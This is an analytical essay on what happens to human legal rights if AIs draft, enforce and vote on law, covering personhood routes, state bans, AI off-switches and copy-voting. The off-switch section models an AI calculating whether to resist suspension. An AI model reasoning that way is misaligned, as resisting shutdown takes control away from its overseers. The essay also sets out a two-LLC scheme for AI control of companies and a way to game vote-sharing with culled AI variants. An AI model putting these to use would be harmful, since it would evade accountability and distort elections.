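# How human legal rights would fare if AIs wrote, voted on and enforced the law

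## What does a legal right need in order to protect anyone?

A legal right is a claim that other people must respect, backed by someone who will act if they do not. Homeowners, tenants, pensioners and prisoners all depend on such rights. Scholars have begun to ask what would happen to these rights if AIs more capable than people wrote, voted on, judged and enforced the law. This matters because some writers see law as a way to live safely with AIs that do not share human values, and no developer can yet guarantee what goals a very capable AI will have. If the law still protected people, they could live alongside such AIs much as they live alongside neighbours whose religion or politics they dislike. The risk is that people might discover the law does not protect them only after humans have stopped running the courts and the police.

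Suppose a retired woman owns her house and draws a state pension, and AIs would undercut her in any job she could do. Withholding her labour would give her no leverage and she has little to sell, so her safety depends on others continuing to obey the law. Everyone has a duty to respect her ownership of the house, but only the state owes her the pension, and it must raise the money each year from whoever is then producing something it can tax.

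She is a legal person, meaning someone or something the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Human beings are natural persons and hold rights in their own right. A company is a juristic person, and the law grants it rights for practical purposes, mainly the economic rights to own property, make contracts and sue. Political rights, such as voting, standing for office and taking part in making law, belong almost entirely to natural persons. AIs currently have neither economic nor political rights. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not, and AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter.

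### Five steps from text to protection

Before a right does the retired owner any good, people have to carry it through five steps:

1. Enactment: legislators write the right into a statute or constitution, with whatever exceptions they choose.
2. Interpretation: judges decide what the words cover when somebody disputes them.
3. Enforcement: police officers keep intruders out of the house, registrars keep her name on the title, and pension officials send the money.
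4. Remedy: when someone violates the right anyway, a court orders them to stop, to give back what they took or to pay for it.
5. Resistance to repeal: enough voters, legislators or judges stand in the way of the next government that would rather be rid of the right.

A failure at any one of these leaves her with only the text. American courts have seen it happen, with no machines involved.

The pension is weak on the first and last items on the list. *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), reprinted by Justia, concerned a man who had come to the US from Bulgaria in 1913 and qualified for old-age benefits in November 1955. The government deported him in July 1956 for having belonged to the Communist Party between 1933 and 1939, and stopped his benefits under a provision Congress had passed in 1954. He argued that the benefits were his property and that the government had taken them in breach of the Fifth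 Amendment (Congressional Research Service, 2014). The US Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that a worker covered by the scheme is not like someone who has bought an annuity, because the benefit depends on a record of earnings and not on the tax paid in. Congress had also reserved from the beginning the "right to alter, amend, or repeal any provision" of the Social Security Act. The Constitution would block a cut-off only if it was "patently arbitrary".

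The justices described Social Security as a scheme in which today's workers support retirees, and many of those workers can expect to draw benefits later. That expectation is probably a large part of why voters leave pensions alone. If the workers were AIs, they or their owners would be paying for retirement benefits that the AIs would never receive.

Legislators can entrench a right, which means making it harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a supermajority such as two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes. Some constitutions also contain unamendable clauses, which no amendment may remove. How well these rules protect a right depends on who votes and who interprets the clauses.

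The house has the firmer protection, because the Fifth Amendment allows the state to take private property only for "public use" and with "just compensation", and the US Constitution is very hard to amend. But Wilhelmina Dery lost her case without any amendment. She had lived in the same house in New London, Connecticut, since her birth in 1918. The city wanted the land for a development plan that it expected to create more than 1,000 jobs. No one alleged that the house was in poor condition; it merely stood inside the development area. In *Kelo et al. v. City of New London et al* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the city by five votes to four. The majority read "public use" as "public purpose", counted economic development as such a purpose, and deferred to the city's judgement that the area needed it.

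The majority still barred cities from taking land from one private owner simply to benefit another. New London also had to pay, so this was not expropriation, which means taking property without the owner's consent and without full payment. Neither limit gives much protection to an owner who wants to stay. To apply the test, a judge must accept someone's view of what the public needs. An AI judge, or a human judge relying on an AI's forecast of jobs and revenue, might follow precedent and still approve removing the retired owner to make room for a data centre.

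Enforcement and remedy both failed in one of the most famous cases in American constitutional law. According to the National Archives' *Marbury v. Madison (1803)*, the outgoing president, John Adams, issued William Marbury a commission as justice of the peace in 1801, and the new secretary of state, James Madison, refused to deliver it. Marbury sued, and the administration did not appear in court for the argument. According to Annenberg Classroom, Chief Justice John Marshall held that Marbury had a right to the commission and that Madison was wrong to withhold it, but avoided awarding it because a direct attack on the administration could have endangered the Court's independence. The formal ground was that Congress could not give the Court the power to issue the order, and the case thereby established that judges may strike down statutes. The opinion, as reprinted by Open Casebook, quotes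 the English principle that "every right, when withheld, must have a remedy", but Marbury received none.

Judges depend on the people who hold the keys, the weapons and the payment files to carry out their orders. If AIs did that work, the retired owner could win her case and still need AIs to obey a court that could not compel them.

Because she needs all five steps, small risks of failure at each one compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 99 per cent chance of holding in any given year and that failures are independent. The chance that all five hold for a year is 0.99⁵, about 95 per cent, and the chance that they hold through a twenty-year retirement is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37 per cent. Pensioners in stable countries do far better than that, largely because people correct failures. An appeal court reverses a bad ruling, for example, or a clerk notices a missed payment and sends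 it.

Repair works because people with different loyalties and blind spots perform the different steps. Heavy reliance on AI could weaken this even if each AI did its own job well on average. Copies of an AI, meaning separate running instances of the same stored model, are likely to share its faults. If the drafting office, the courts and the pension agency all ran copies of the same model, a mistake in a statute could pass through all three unnoticed.

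### Tools, officials, rights-holders and voters

People who worry about AIs "taking over the law" may mean any of four situations, and the retired owner's position differs in each.

AIs may be tools of human officials. A legislator asks for a draft or a judge asks for a summary of the precedents, and a human signs the result and is accountable for it. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) points out that AIs can already generate legislation, interpret contracts and write judicial opinions. As long as the human really decides, the retired owner can vote against the legislator and appeal the judge's decision. But the signature can become a formality. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), politicians all but promise in public to rubber-stamp whatever their AI advises.

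An AI becomes an official when its decision, such as rejecting the pension claim, takes effect without a human's approval. It needs no rights of its own to do this, because the law could still treat it as government property while it decided thousands of claims a day. Kolt classes AIs that write, interpret and administer law as producers and enforcers of law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AIs could then shape the content of the law that governs them, and so in effect write their own law without legitimate authority. The paper compares this with regulatory capture, where an industry comes to control the agency meant to restrain it. As one possible response, it proposes limiting the part AIs play in lawmaking and keeping consequential legal decisions in human hands. That would protect the retired owner, provided the humans could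 still follow what they were deciding.

An AI with economic rights could own the house next to the retired owner's, buy up the mortgages on the street and sue her over the boundary, all without writing a law or casting a vote. Companies already do all of this. Her opponent would be richer and better advised, and could exhaust her in a long lawsuit. The danger is mostly to how her rights are interpreted and whether she can get a remedy. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AIs with the higher cognitive faculties that ground human personhood could also have a claim to political standing, whether or not they were sentient, and that the resulting instability would not justify refusing them. Legislators in some US states have instead considered bills to deny AIs legal personhood in advance.

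AIs could form a voting majority only if they had political rights. Copying matters most for these rights, because an operator could add voters by starting more copies. An AI majority could then repeal the pension while following every procedure correctly. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) considers organisations whose members govern them online, with votes attached to digital tokens, and warns that AI agents with enough voting power might carry out the preferences of the few people who operate the models. In that case, the retired owner would have lost her pension to a small group of humans using AIs.

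In the scenario with the rubber-stamping politicians, some countries later grant AIs individual rights, and the AIs then run for office themselves. But a country could also use AI judges for a century without ever giving AIs individual rights, such as the right to open a bank account.

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in November that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (AIs that outperform humans at thinking in general). Mills also reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI had argued publicly for keeping people in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, but Axios stood by its report. In *Anthropic CEO warns against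 handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei distinguished AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task such as driving a car.

### Hanson's proposal

The economist Robin Hanson argued for relying on law in a short blog post, *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He had just attended a workshop where most of the experts present agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they had missed the larger point. He argued that someone forced to move abroad would look for a country where they could prosper and where the law kept predators in check, rather than choose one by how its people answer survey questions about their values. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, humans should want them to be law-abiding and productive, as they should want immigrants to be. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans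 are like retirees choosing a country to live in, with few skills to offer and mostly needing the locals to respect their property. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they use with humans, Hanson expected people to have a long and prosperous future, with a "retirement income" that bought a comfortable if not central place in a very rich world.

An early reply, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, granted that law matters more than shared tastes, but observed that advocates of shared values were instead seeking an AI that wanted humans to have good lives. In principle, that would be far better than trading with an AI that did not care. A commenter under Hanson's post asked why engineers who could make a robot value obedience to law would stop there. Both replies are strong if engineers can reliably choose what an AI values. Hanson's proposal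 is more attractive if they can make an AI law-abiding but can control little else about its values.

The harder problem is who controls the law. A retiree chooses among countries with known records and can usually leave again, whereas humanity would have only one destination and could not leave. Law-abiding AIs obey the law as it stands, which secures enforcement and much of remedy, but a law-abiding majority could still repeal the pension and then lawfully withhold the payment. Hanson saw part of this problem. He wrote that natives of a democracy facing mass immigration might worry that the newcomers "could vote to overturn the law", and he would have liked robots to vote like most voters, if robots could vote at all. So he must assume either that humans keep control over changes to the law, or that the AIs who control it have reasons not to change it.

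His condition that robots use the same law among themselves is an attempt at the second. It works better for the house than for the pension, because AIs that owned things might well need a general law of property, and repealing it would hurt them too. They would not have the same need for a statute that pays retired humans.

A general property rule would protect a human's house only if the AIs applied the rule to humans. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, disputes that they would. Two AIs could agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that people owned anything. The supplement imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all of the big decisions, and require the human residents to obey. It predicts that the humans would soon hold almost all the real power, because although the laws were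 enacted in the mice's favor, humans control every other step in putting them into effect.

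## How could AIs gain legal standing?

AIs begin as property, so before one could buy a house or sue its neighbour, it would need legal standing, which here means that the law treats it as a person. (Lawyers also use "standing" more narrowly, for the right to bring a particular case.) An AI might acquire standing in three ways. A court or legislature could recognise it as a natural person because of what it is. A legislature could make it a juristic person because that would be useful. Or the AI could control a company, which is already a legal person, without becoming one itself. The route affects which rights AIs would hold and whether humans could later revoke them.

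### Recognition as a natural person

States create companies, whereas natural persons exist before the state recognises them. A birth certificate, for example, only records that someone exists. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* traces a natural person's rights to facts about their nature, such as their dignity. Someone arguing that an AI should be recognised as a natural person would therefore have to show that it already has whatever grounds human rights.

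In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) suggest traits that might qualify an AI for legal standing: the ability to reason, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, and sentience or consciousness. They would add a robust inclination to act morally and the ability to make and keep promises. They leave open which of these are necessary, but judge that today's language models do not qualify.

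The identity requirement is hard to apply to software. A language model runs as a vast number of short-lived instances on many servers. If one instance promises to repair the retired owner's roof, it is unclear which of the others she could hold to the promise. Alexander and Simon think some robots would be easier cases, such as one that stores its memory on board, shares its hardware with no other system and has no backup. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, would go further and require a single, unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good and bad. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious at all, and that any consciousness in the leading systems would be the wrong kind for personhood because those systems run like swarms.

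Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness in an AI, but a judge might not wait for one. Alexander's research group, the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship, points out that much of the law relies on what people say and write, not on scientific measurements of their mental states. AIs can already speak and write, so a court could grant an AI legal standing on evidence that a neuroscientist would dismiss.

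### Juristic personhood by statute

A legislature could let AIs sign contracts without deciding whether they are conscious. Hoel and Aguirre note that lawyers traditionally credit Pope Innocent IV with the idea that a non-human entity can have legal rights. His commentary on church law, written around 1250, explained how a monastery could have rights. He insisted that these rights differ in kind from those of natural persons, because a monastery has no soul.

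*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer, often to solve a concrete problem. It argues that lawmakers can confer some of these without the others. A legislature might, for instance, require a delivery robot to carry insurance and answer lawsuits without letting it own land.

Another attraction for humans, according to Alexander and Simon, is that the law already has an off-switch, because the state creates juristic persons and can therefore dissolve them. A natural person's fundamental rights do not depend on the state's permission in this way.

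### Control of a company

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that an AI could get most of the practical benefits of personhood without any new legislation. His construction uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a form of company whose owners are called members and can write most of its internal rules themselves in an operating agreement. In the two-company version:

1. A human founder sets up two LLCs, A and B, and is at first the only member of each.
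2. The founder gives each company an operating agreement that commits it to act as a particular AI system directs.
3. The founder makes A a member of B, and B a member of A.
4. The founder withdraws from both.

Two companies are needed because many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for some period, often 90 days. With two, each company is the other's member. No human owns or manages either company, and the AI decides what both do. The AI has no rights of its own, but it can use the companies' economic rights, including against the retired owner.

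The arrangement rests on a serious reading of the statutes, but no court appears to have upheld it. A judge might well treat two companies that own only each other as a sham, and hold the founder responsible for what they did. Banks are another obstacle, since in many countries they must identify a human who controls a company before opening an account for it.

Lawmakers could make the trick unnecessary by creating a type of company that AIs can run themselves. According to Hoel and Aguirre, Delaware, where a large share of American companies are registered, is exploring an entity resembling a single-member LLC that an AI agent would run entirely. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, reported that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, set out the idea of "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June. Neither idea is law yet, but either would matter beyond the place that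 adopted it, because states generally let companies from elsewhere own property and do business. The retired owner could have an AI-run company as a neighbour even if her own legislators had never considered the question.

### What American states have banned

Four states bar AI personhood by statute. Idaho was the first, in 2022. Its law, reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), provides that AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota redefined "person" in 2023. Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361*, the term covers individuals, organisations and government bodies but excludes "artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". Tennessee adopted a similar definition in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), it also excludes algorithms, software,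 computer hardware and "any type of machine".

Utah's 2024 ban is the most thorough. Under the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI or ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. The accompanying definitions (Utah Legislature, 2024) cover both the rights of individuals and the rights of other persons, so the ban closes the first two routes. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, asked a Utah court to strike down the law as vague and unconstitutional.

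Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy the list of eleven word for word, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Washington bill came three months after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to a river, and the bill's sponsor presented it as an answer to "a radical, anti-development agenda". In most of these states, legislators never debated AI consciousness as an issue in its own right.

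More recent bills target AI specifically, and their sponsors worry mostly about blame. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard told reporters that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would". He feared that a company with self-driving cars might blame a crash on the AI, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). His bill passed the state House but stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), though he may revive the idea. Kentucky has a newer proposal. In *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, James (2026) reported in September that Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability. In Minnesota the dispute is about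 speech, and voters may have to decide on a proposed amendment against free speech for AI. The Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship lists a May 2026 article on the amendment by Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo.

None of the four enacted bans clearly blocks the company route. A company that follows an AI's instructions is still a company, and North Dakota's definition of a person expressly includes organisations. A Missouri Senate bill comes closer, because it would stop an AI from owning property or serving as a manager or director, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). But in Bayern's arrangement the AI doesn't have to hold any office, because the operating agreement obliges the company to do what the AI directs. A court would have to decide whether that made the AI a manager.

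The bans also give the retired owner little protection against a future legislature, although they do restrain judges. Utah's ban applies to the legislature too, but one legislature generally cannot stop the next from repealing an ordinary statute, so a ban would last only while a majority wanted to keep it.

### What standing would do before any AI could vote

Today, if the retired owner has a dispute with a data centre, the law treats the AI running inside it as equipment. A court can order the operator to switch the AI off, and the operator loses money. Once the AI is a legal person, the judge also has to consider the AI's rights.

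Juristic personhood for AIs could first hurt people when they seek a remedy. Suppose a self-driving car hits a woman, and the law treats the driving system as a separate person with its own liabilities and 500 dollars in its account. She could win her case and collect almost nothing while the manufacturer kept its profits. This problem worries Maynard, and the Missouri Senate bill would deal with it by making the AI's owner or user responsible. A statute that created AI persons could do the same, or could require the AIs to carry insurance.

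Natural personhood for AIs would affect how judges ranked the retired owner's claims. Alexander and Simon explain that human rights law places fundamental rights above others, such as property rights. They expect an AI person's fundamental rights to include continued existence, which would protect it from permanent deletion. The owner's claim to her house is only a property claim. If the city wanted her land for a server hall that an AI person needed to survive, rather than for jobs as in *Kelo*, her right could be the weaker one.

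But judges would not have to choose between demolishing her house and deleting an AI if they could suspend the AI instead. Alexander and Simon base their case for a mandatory off-switch on this possibility. They are responding to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark, all of whom oppose AI rights and fear that such rights would make it unlawful to shut down a dangerous system.

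Alexander and Simon distinguish between an off-switch and a kill-switch. A kill-switch destroys the AI. An off-switch stops it running but preserves its weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model, and its state at the moment it stopped. A suspended AI therefore loses its liberty for a while but still exists. Courts already allow governments to restrict liberty for public safety, for example through quarantine and the compulsory commitment of dangerous patients, but generally require them to use the least restrictive means that will work. Since suspension removes the danger without destroying the AI, Alexander and Simon conclude that the law would permit it in almost every case where safety was at stake. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

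The government would still owe the AI a fair procedure. US courts decide how much procedure someone is due by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest. Alexander and Simon imagine a specialised AI without personhood that monitors AI persons and suspends any that show signs of danger. A board then reviews the case, and an agent the suspended AI chose in advance speaks for it. The government would have to review each suspension periodically and perhaps show each time that no new technique could make the AI safe to restart, because a suspension that never ended would amount to deletion.

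This is a persuasive reading of present law, and it answers the fear that rights alone would make an off-switch illegal. It is less reassuring about who would operate the switch. The review board they propose includes both AI persons and humans, but they do not say in what proportion. They also suggest that the government might have to spend a certain amount each year looking for ways to return suspended AIs to society. That money would come from the same budget as the retired owner's pension.

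A harder problem is whether a capable AI would let anyone switch it off. Alexander and Simon argue that rights could help, because an AI that trusts the courts to restart it has less reason to resist. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI values its continued existence at 100 and would lose 30 by resisting. If it expects nine suspensions in ten to end in deletion, accepting one means an expected loss of 90, so it resists. If the courts can reduce that to one in ten, the expected loss falls to 10, and it complies. This works only if the AI believes the guarantee and values its survival in roughly this way. An AI that cared more about finishing an urgent project might resist even a short pause.

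### From owning property to voting

Hoel and Aguirre think almost any grant of rights to AIs, including allowing companies run only by machines, would put humans on a slippery slope, which they expect to end in a "rights monster" that disempowers people. They recommend that natural persons stay in control of AI systems, that AIs be registered, and that their decisions be readable in court.

Economic rights do not automatically lead to voting rights. Companies have held economic rights for centuries, but they generally cannot vote, except in some Delaware towns. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* notes the same division of rights.

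The comparison with companies offers limited reassurance, because most shareholders and directors can already vote and have little need for the company to vote too. An AI that ran its own company and paid taxes would have no human to vote on its behalf, and it could complain of taxation without representation. Married women in New York State gained the right to own property in their own names in 1848 and the vote in 1917. Owning property did not win them the vote by itself, but it made denying them the vote harder to defend.

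The women's claim succeeded because they were human beings with the same interests in good government as men. An AI recognised as a natural person could use the argument of *Artificial Persons* to base a similar claim on the qualities that had earned it recognition. An AI that is a person only so that it can carry insurance has no such argument. Natural personhood therefore seems much more likely than a narrow statute to lead to political rights.

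Even a narrow statute could lead to broader rights for AIs than its drafters intended. American lawyers argue by analogy, and Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks they could build a plausible case for AI personhood on the rights that courts have given to corporations. Those rights include political speech. In 2010 the US Supreme Court allowed companies to spend unlimited sums on independent political advertising. An AI-run company that inherited this right could campaign against the pension without casting a vote. Hoel and Aguirre are more persuasive on this point, because humans can lose control of politics to a class of owners that never gets the vote.

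In *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Alexander and Lucius Caviola, who studies attitudes to digital minds, nevertheless oppose a blanket ban for now. They grant that AIs might use property and contracts to gain power at everyone else's expense, and that one company could create a huge number of digital voters. But they reply that a sufficiently powerful AI might gain power without legal status anyway, and that legislators could ban AI voting, or AI access to bank accounts, without banning AI personhood entirely.

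Alexander and Caviola also see a possible benefit for humans. An AI with goals of its own needs money and computing power to pursue them, so a court that could take these away would have a way to punish it. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a similar but fuller case for economic rights. If the law treats the AI only as an object, victims must find a human at fault, which could be hard when nobody ordered or foresaw what the AI did. Alexander and Caviola admit that it is unclear whether legal incentives would work on AIs, and would like to see small trials.

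Their objection that a ban is hard to undo is weaker. A legislature can repeal an ordinary statute far more easily than it can take rights away from millions of AIs that already own property and employ lawyers. If lawmakers are unsure, this is a reason to wait before granting broad rights. It does not justify declaring that no AI could ever be conscious, as several of the newer bills do, because legislators have no way of knowing that.

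### Freedom as a gift

Caviola has also argued that humans might grant AIs freedom voluntarily, without anyone seizing power or exploiting a loophole in company law. People grow attached to their AI companions, and *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* discusses what will happen when they want to marry a robot, leave it an inheritance or emancipate it, none of which they can do with an object. Legislators are already reacting to the possibility of marriage, and a Wisconsin bill this year would have barred AIs from marrying. A widower who wanted to leave his house to the AI that had kept him company for ten years would be a sympathetic witness at a hearing, and the AI might also win sympathy if it testified.

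Few voters support giving AIs rights. In a June 2026 poll, 77 per cent saw AI as a tool and 11 per cent would eventually allow it rights. These answers are a poor guide to what the same people will think after a decade of living with much more capable AIs. Some routes to legal standing also wouldn't need voters' approval, since a state could authorise AI-run companies in a technical bill that few voters heard about.

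If voters granted AIs natural personhood, they could not legitimately reverse the decision later. Alexander and Simon describe a natural person's fundamental rights as rights that no state may revoke. A legislature could dissolve AI companies it regretted creating, but to undo natural personhood it would have to strip recognised persons of their rights because the majority found them inconvenient. The retired owner has good reason to fear that precedent.

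## What happens to voting when voters can be copied?

Democracies give every adult citizen one vote and let citizens have as many children as they like. These rules are compatible because raising a child is slow and expensive, and because children often vote differently from their parents. An AI with both rights could start a copy of itself in minutes, and the copy would probably vote the same way.

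The law professor Ryan Calo (2015) described a "Copy or Vote Paradox" in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*. He imagined an AI that announces it is self-aware, a claim nobody can discredit. It claims a right to copy itself, the only way it knows to reproduce, because the US Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man" in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). The copies then want to count towards representation in Congress, and eventually to vote. Calo thought that granting all of this would overwhelm the system of government, but he left open whether the state should take away the right to copy or the right to take part. He doubted that AI would approach human intelligence in the foreseeable future, and used the puzzle to show what scholars miss when they consider one right at a time.

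The demand for representation could matter before any AI voted. American states receive seats in the House of Representatives according to their populations, including people who cannot vote. If the census counted AIs as people, a state full of data centres would gain seats, and its human voters would choose the extra members. Slave states gained seats in a similar way before the Civil War, because the Constitution counted three-fifths of the people they enslaved.

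Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Reliability matters because making copies would be a poor way to win an election if they drifted apart politically, as human children do.

### Eighteen doublings

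Suppose a country with 260 million human voters, roughly the number of adults in the United States, gives the vote to 1,000 AIs. If the number of AIs doubles every month, they will outnumber the human voters after 18 months, when there will be about 262 million of them.

| Month | AI voters | Share of all voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | under 0.001% |
| 12 | 4,096,000 | 1.6% |
| 15 | 32,768,000 | 11% |
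| 17 | 131,072,000 | 34% |
| 18 | 262,144,000 | 50.2% |

For the first year, the AIs would look like a negligible minority. Americans elect the House every two years, so AIs could go from having almost no influence on one election to deciding the next.

The monthly doubling is an assumption. If the AIs doubled once a year, they would need eighteen years, about as long as a baby takes to reach voting age. Starting with one AI instead of 1,000 would add only ten doublings.

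Computing hardware is the real limit on how many AIs can run. Each one needs chips and electricity, and nobody could double the world's data centres every month for long. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues that manufacturers can expand hardware quickly as long as the hardware's output covers its cost, and that the number of digital minds could grow exponentially until other constraints stop it.

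But an operator that already ran millions of AIs for other work would need no new hardware and would only have to register them to vote. An operator could also register more AIs than it can run at once. If a suspended AI kept its vote, as a human patient in a coma generally does, the operator could run its AIs in turn. At ten minutes a ballot, 144 AIs could vote each day on a machine that runs one at a time, or 2,016 over two weeks of early voting.

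### Companies at the polls in Delaware

Some towns in Delaware have already dealt with voters that are cheap to create. Newark used to let every property owner, human or company, vote in referendums on borrowing. According to a local press report, *Only person with ‘heartbeat,’ not companies, should vote in Newark elections* (2019), a resident who owned a house had one vote, but she could get a second by transferring the house to a new LLC and voting as its representative.

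In June 2018, Newark, Delaware, held a referendum on 28 million dollars of capital spending. A property manager cast 31 votes on behalf of 31 LLCs, each of which owned a parcel of land, according to Delaware Public Media's *Legislation introduced to limit LLC votes in Newark elections*. The company votes did not affect the result, because all four questions passed by wide margins (*Newark asks state to eliminate LLC voting rights from city charter*, 2019). The city council still asked the state legislature to end the practice, and the legislature did so in July 2019. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend the Charter of the City of Newark* gives each human owner one vote, however many parcels they own, and defines a "natural person" as "a human being". Human owners who live elsewhere can still vote.

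Fenwick Island, a beach town with about 400 full-time residents, still lets companies vote in town council elections as well as referendums. Since 2008, its charter has given the council vote to trusts, partnerships, LLCs and corporations that own property there. One of these voters is a 65-room hotel (Nissenbaum, 2026, *In Delaware, corporations can vote in local elections*). WHYY's *‘The stuff of science fiction’* reported that the town had 214 such entities on its rolls, 12 per cent of its registered voters.

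Entities cast 109 votes in the 2024 election, nearly a quarter of the total, according to Spotlight Delaware. The last of the three winners beat the only loser by 55 votes. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that the entities could have decided the result. That is possible, but if each entity backed one of those two candidates, about three-quarters of them would have had to choose the winner. Mayor Natalie Magdeburger replied that family or marital trusts own most of the town's properties, and that owners who pay taxes should have a say.

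The ACLU of Delaware sued the town in December 2025. Judge Craig Karsnitz (2026) dismissed the case in *American Civil Liberties Union of Delaware v. The Town of Fenwick Island*, opening his opinion by asking what a "person" is. According to Spotlight Delaware, he reasoned that legislators could give such entities votes because the state already recognised them elsewhere in the law. He called the idea of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, controlling a small town "frightening and the stuff of science fiction".

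The ACLU appealed, but on 13 November the Delaware Supreme Court paused the appeal to give legislators time to consider a constitutional amendment, according to the ACLU of Delaware. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 430* (2026) would allow only natural persons to vote in any election in the state. Legislators passed it in June by the required two-thirds of each house, but the next General Assembly must pass it again. Meanwhile, the town called off its August election because only two candidates had filed for three seats, according to the Town of Fenwick Island's *Official Notice of Election Cancellation* (2026).

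Fenwick Island has a protection that Newark lacked. The town's rules require each entity's ballot to be cast by an adult citizen who holds a notarised power of attorney, and nobody may vote more than once, whether as a resident or for an entity. Any number of companies can own shares in one beach house and register to vote, but someone who set up 1,000 of them would still have to find 1,000 humans to cast the ballots. If AIs could cast ballots, an operator would no longer need those humans.

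### Keeping the vote for humans

The simplest fix is to let only humans vote, so that copying an AI adds no votes, but the law needs careful wording. The Delaware General Assembly's *DE HB430* bars corporations and "other artificial entities" from counting as natural persons for voting. If a court had already recognised an AI as a natural person, the AI's lawyers could argue that "other artificial entities" covers only legal creations such as trusts. Newark's definition, "a human being", is harder to get around.

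Even that definition would leave disputes about emulations, which are software reproductions of a particular brain. Suppose the retired owner dies, and a company runs an emulation of her that remembers buying the house and asks about her grandchildren. Her family might insist that she is still a human being. If a court agreed, each of a hundred emulations of her could claim a vote.

Limiting the vote to humans would also leave AIs free to influence human voters, for example through political advertising by AI-run companies. But it stops operators from winning elections by making copies, which no other repair does as dependably, and the main argument against it is moral.

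In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her mental abilities match or exceed those of a normal adult. The company sells her labour and discourages her from forming political views because those views might anger customers. She must live by society's rules but cannot vote, own property or choose to sign a contract. Bradley and Saad argue that this wrongs her, because a rational agent with her abilities has a significant interest in having a say in the arrangements that affect her.

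This is hard to answer for a single Emma. People without property or schooling won the vote partly by arguing that the law bound them and that others would neglect their interests, and Emma could argue the same. Shulman and Bostrom take the danger of copying seriously, but they also want anyone who would reserve privileges for humans to consider whether that position resembles a doctrine of racial supremacy.

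Shulman and Bostrom answer the moral objection by imagining that humans could also make any number of exact copies of themselves. They expect that countries would then amend their constitutions to keep elections from going to whoever could afford the most voting clones. A person who made copies might have to share her vote with them. If humans would accept such a limit for themselves, imposing it on AIs need not be prejudice against machines.

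This is a good argument for limiting the votes that copying can produce, but it doesn't justify giving AIs no vote at all. A woman who cloned herself a thousand times would still have a share of one vote, and by the same reasoning so should Emma. Governments could avoid the conflict by not building AIs like her. Bradley and Saad would delay creating such systems until the ethical problems are resolved, though they suspect it may be unrealistic to avoid creating them altogether. If such AIs exist, legislators who accept the moral objection need a way to give them some political voice without letting them or their operators take over.

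### Sharing one vote among copies

Vote-sharing follows from the clone argument. If an AI makes 999 exact copies of itself, each of the 1,000 gets a thousandth of a vote, so the AI gains no voting power by copying itself.

An operator can defeat a rule that covers only exact copies by making each of its AIs slightly different. Suppose it wants to repeal the state pension. It takes one model and trains 1,000 versions a little further, one on cookery books, another on chess games, and so on. It then asks each version about the pension, and deletes and replaces any that would keep it. The operator ends up with 1,000 votes under the rule, because its AIs are all distinct even though they agree on the only issue it cares about.

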